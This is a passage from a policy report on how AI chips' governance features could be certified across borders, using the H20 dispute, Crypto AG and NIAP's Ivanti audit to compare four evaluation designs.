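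The US scheme, by contrast, stopped accepting evaluations based on EALs in 2013, according to Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*. US profiles generally use AVA_VAN.1, so the scheme doesn't routinely carry out the kind of evaluation these features need, even though the US designs most AI accelerators. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, citing limited demand and the declining relevance of evaluating individual products.

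China certifies products under its own schemes. Its national standard GB/T 18336 adopts the Common Criteria, so Chinese and American evaluators could use the same grades. But neither country has agreed to accept the other's results.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export limits. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator invoked Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. The US had let NVIDIA resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier.

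The regulator's two grounds were that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account reportedly close to Chinese state television, went further and alleged that hardware backdoors could switch off the H20, according to *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc* on the Vietnamese technology site dientuungdung.vn. The reports of these claims include no technical evidence.

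NVIDIA answered that its chips have no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", as quoted in The Independent's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*. Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, had claimed that many chips, including NVIDIA's, already contained technology for verifying location, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*. Both statements could be true, because NVIDIA's denial doesn't cover location, and a location check doesn't require remote control of the chip.

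An ordinary certificate would not have settled the dispute. A FIPS 140 certificate for the H20's encryption would not have covered any shutdown command elsewhere on the chip, and NVIDIA's documents could describe only the functions it chose to declare. A bill still before Congress was also enough to raise suspicion about chips already on sale. If the US makes location checks compulsory, vendors will have to convince buyers that the declared feature does only what they say it does, which is harder than denying that they built one.

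Trade resumed slowly. In December 2025, the Trump administration allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China. By May 2026, it had approved nearly 900,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, were reported only in August, in James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. In November, The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) still described NVIDIA's H200 sales to China as small and Beijing as slow to approve purchases.

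Security may not be China's main reason for holding back. James also points to its push for semiconductor independence and the growing market share of Chinese chips. If Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese processors, even a very good certificate for an American one may not change its decision. A certificate would probably matter more to buyers in countries without a domestic alternative.

The US has reasons for distrust too. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on a US trade blacklist because of its military research, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier in October 2026, according to Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. A location check accurate to a few hundred kilometres would have shown that the chips were in China, where the US now allows some H200 sales, but not who was using them. The licence rules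 also require safeguards against remote use by blacklisted institutions, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's China Problem Deepens as Blacklisted, PLA-Linked University Acquires H200 Chips*. To verify compliance, a feature would have to report on users or workloads, which buyers would find more intrusive than a location report.

Chinese companies have some say in the terms. Alibaba and ByteDance commented on the conditions Washington planned to attach to the sales, according to a summary of testimony by NVIDIA's top lawyer that a congressional committee released in December 2026. The companies might be able to negotiate over testing in the same way.

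### The precedent of Crypto AG

Governments have bought security products from a secretly compromised supplier. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The company sold machines to more than 100 countries, and many of the machines had weakened ciphers that let the agencies read the messages. The Germans left the partnership in the 1990s, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018.

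Buyers who chose Crypto AG because it was based in a neutral country relied on the wrong evidence. Routine product testing might not have helped them, because a machine can implement its specified cipher correctly even when the cipher is weak. Laboratories faced the same problem with Dual_EC_DRBG. To find the weakness in a Crypto AG machine, a customer needed its own cryptographers and the full design.

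The Crypto AG case gives foreign governments a good reason to ask for evidence they can check themselves, regardless of the vendor's nationality or who signed the certificate. It is not evidence against NVIDIA or any other chip maker.

### Four designs for a certificate across borders

The four designs below differ mainly in who gets to examine the chip.

| Design | Whom it could convince | What the vendor must reveal | Would this help attackers? |
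| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exporter's own scheme | The exporting government and close allies | Design documents, to one laboratory and one government | Little, unless the documents leak |
| Parallel evaluation by a laboratory from each side | Possibly all three audiences | The same documents, to a laboratory the buyer trusts | Yes, if the laboratory passes on what it learns |
| Open design with randomly sampled chips | Mainly foreign buyers | The security controller's source code to everyone, and its layout to inspectors | Yes, though defenders see the same code |
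| Joint inspection | Mainly treaty partners | Reference images and access to sites, for inspectors from both sides | Somewhat, because owners learn what inspectors look for |

### The exporter's own scheme

If the US took the simplest choice and certified the feature under its own scheme, a Chinese regulator would have little reason to accept that a chip has no hidden function. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is at the centre of the suspicions about Dual_EC_DRBG, runs that scheme through NIAP. Another country's scheme may not solve the problem, because Spain's certifying body belongs to its National Intelligence Centre and Canada's to its signals intelligence agency.

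Even the US government should be cautious about its own certification scheme. *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025) examines the certification of two remote-access and network-control products from Ivanti, a US software company. The testing laboratory searched public records for flaws in October 2023. On 10 January 2024, Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and it disclosed three more by 8 February. The laboratory did a second search and some retesting on 6 February, but NIAP officials told the auditors that they were unaware of the fifth flaw when they certified both products on 23 February.

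The auditors warned NIAP in May 2024, but the products were still on its approved list at the end of July 2025. NSA officials said they had no policy allowing them to remove products when new flaws emerged, although NIAP's own manual provides for withdrawing a certificate if a product no longer meets its criteria. NIAP also let vendors and laboratories decide which features to test, so a device that was both a router and a remote-access gateway could earn a certificate for only one function. If the same rules applied to an AI chip, its vendor could have the encryption tested but not the location check. By September 2025, the NSA had agreed to or completed five of the auditors' six recommendations.

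The exporting government may also want sales to continue. The US collects a 25 percent tariff on the value of H200s that pass through the country on the way to China. An official who fails a chip's governance feature would block that revenue as well as the vendor's.

### Parallel evaluation

In a parallel evaluation, the exporter and the buyer would each choose a laboratory, and the vendor would give both laboratories the same documents and samples. This would weaken the vendor's influence over them, though the two governments would need to agree on who pays.

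In the simple model used earlier, adding a second laboratory would raise the chance of finding a flaw within three months only from about 12 percent to about 22 percent. The bigger advantage is that the two laboratories would look for different things. The buyer's laboratory would have strong reason to search for a remote shutdown command, while the exporter's would concentrate on ways to bypass the feature.

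But the buyer's laboratory might not report everything it finds. If its staff discover that a voltage glitch makes the chip skip its licence check, their government may gain more by keeping the method secret than by letting the vendor fix it. The exporter's laboratory therefore can't treat a lack of reported flaws as evidence that the feature is secure.

The exporter should also assume that the owner will learn whatever the buyer's laboratory learned. The attack described earlier that scored exactly 31 points relied on documents under a non-disclosure agreement. If those became public, the score would drop to 29 and the chip would no longer pass AVA_VAN.5. A chip should therefore have to reach 31 without any points for secrecy. The vendor can achieve this by making the attack more difficult.

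The vendor could limit the leak by letting the buyer's specialists read the documents only at the vendor's own site, the reverse of the arrangement at Britain's Huawei centre. The specialists would still remember what they read, and US export rules might forbid showing some design files to Chinese nationals.

A laboratory in a third country might be easier for both sides to accept. Singapore, India and Malaysia all issue Common Criteria certificates, and a vendor can use a foreign scheme, as MK Smart did in Spain. After Crypto AG, though, neutrality alone shouldn't satisfy anyone, so each side should be able to send observers, as SOG-IS members did before accepting a new certifying body. SOG-IS also let its members make separate agreements for sensitive government systems, and the US and a chip buyer could make a similar agreement.

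### Open designs and randomly sampled chips

A vendor could instead publish the design of the part that enforces the feature. OpenTitan, from Google and its partners, is an open-source design for a security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is an open design for a security block inside data-centre processors. It checks the firmware at start-up and signs reports about it, so it could support an attested report, but it would not be enough by itself for a licence or usage meter.

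With the source code, the buyer's specialists can look for hidden functions without asking the vendor's permission. They must then check that the chips they received match the code, which requires the physical layout. Vendors usually keep the layout confidential because it contains the chip factory's own designs. A buyer could get the layout of the security block under a non-disclosure agreement, pick chips at random, and have a laboratory image them.

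If someone had altered 10 percent of a shipment, a random sample of 29 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. Testing would destroy the sample, costing the buyer $870,000 at an assumed $30,000 per chip. One microscope would need about six weeks to image a 1 mm² block on each chip.

Random sampling is much weaker against a targeted attack. If an intelligence agency alters only five chips in a shipment of 10,000 because it knows they are going to a defence ministry, a sample of 299 chips has only about a 14 percent chance of including one of them. A cheaper defence is for the buyer to mix the chips after delivery and assign them at random, so that nobody can know in advance which ones the ministry will use.

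Attackers can read a published design too, though secrecy didn't stop outsiders from working out Infineon's key generation. Publishing the design would probably help the exporter in the long run if the vendor did it well before shipping the chips, while a flaw was still easy to fix. If the vendor published only after selling 100,000 chips, attackers would benefit more.

An open security block also leaves most of the accelerator closed. The buyer would need evidence that nothing else on the chip can read the buyer's data or shut the chip down. Whoever holds the key that signs firmware updates could add a function after the inspection. To guard against this, the buyer would need the source code for each update, a repeatable build to match it to the installed file, and a chip that accepts updates only with the buyer's approval. The exporter would object to the approval requirement, because the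 buyer could refuse a patch that closes a bypass. As a compromise, the chip could require each update only after a fixed period, such as 60 days from receiving it, to give the buyer's specialists time to examine it.

### Joint inspection

A treaty partner needs assurance for as long as the agreement lasts, and someone could alter the chips after delivery. Arms-control agreements offer a model. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites to confirm that the other side had eliminated its missiles. For AI chips, inspectors from both sides could choose accelerators at random in a data centre, check them for tampering, and send a few to a laboratory that both sides staff.

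Each side would also have to trust the equipment. If the host country supplied the scanner, it might have programmed the device to pass altered chips. If the visitors brought one, the host might fear that it was recording data from nearby servers. One solution is for the host to supply several identical scanners and let the visitors pick one to use and another to take home and dismantle. The host would have to prepare every scanner honestly, because it couldn't know which one the visitors would open.

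Inspectors looking for tamper marks need reference images of an untouched chip and its casing but, unlike evaluators, they don't need the circuit design. The images could still help an owner tamper undetected, by practising on spare chips until the marks no longer showed. The treaty could keep some features of the seals secret from the host, but the host would then suspect that those features did something else. Seals that vary randomly from chip to chip, such as a pattern of particles in resin, might be better. Both sides could photograph each seal before delivery, and knowing the pattern wouldn't make it easy to reproduce.

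Inspection visits would reveal how many chips a site has and perhaps who its customers are, so a government might accept them only at declared sites, leaving chips elsewhere uninspected. Inspectors would also need a way to settle disputes, since a suspicious mark may come from a repair or careless handling. SOG-IS members who can't resolve a disagreement may stop recognising the disputed certificate, but a similar response under a treaty could end the agreement over one damaged seal. A treaty could instead require both sides to keep sealed samples from each production batch and repeat the disputed test on one of them, in a laboratory they agreed on beforehand.
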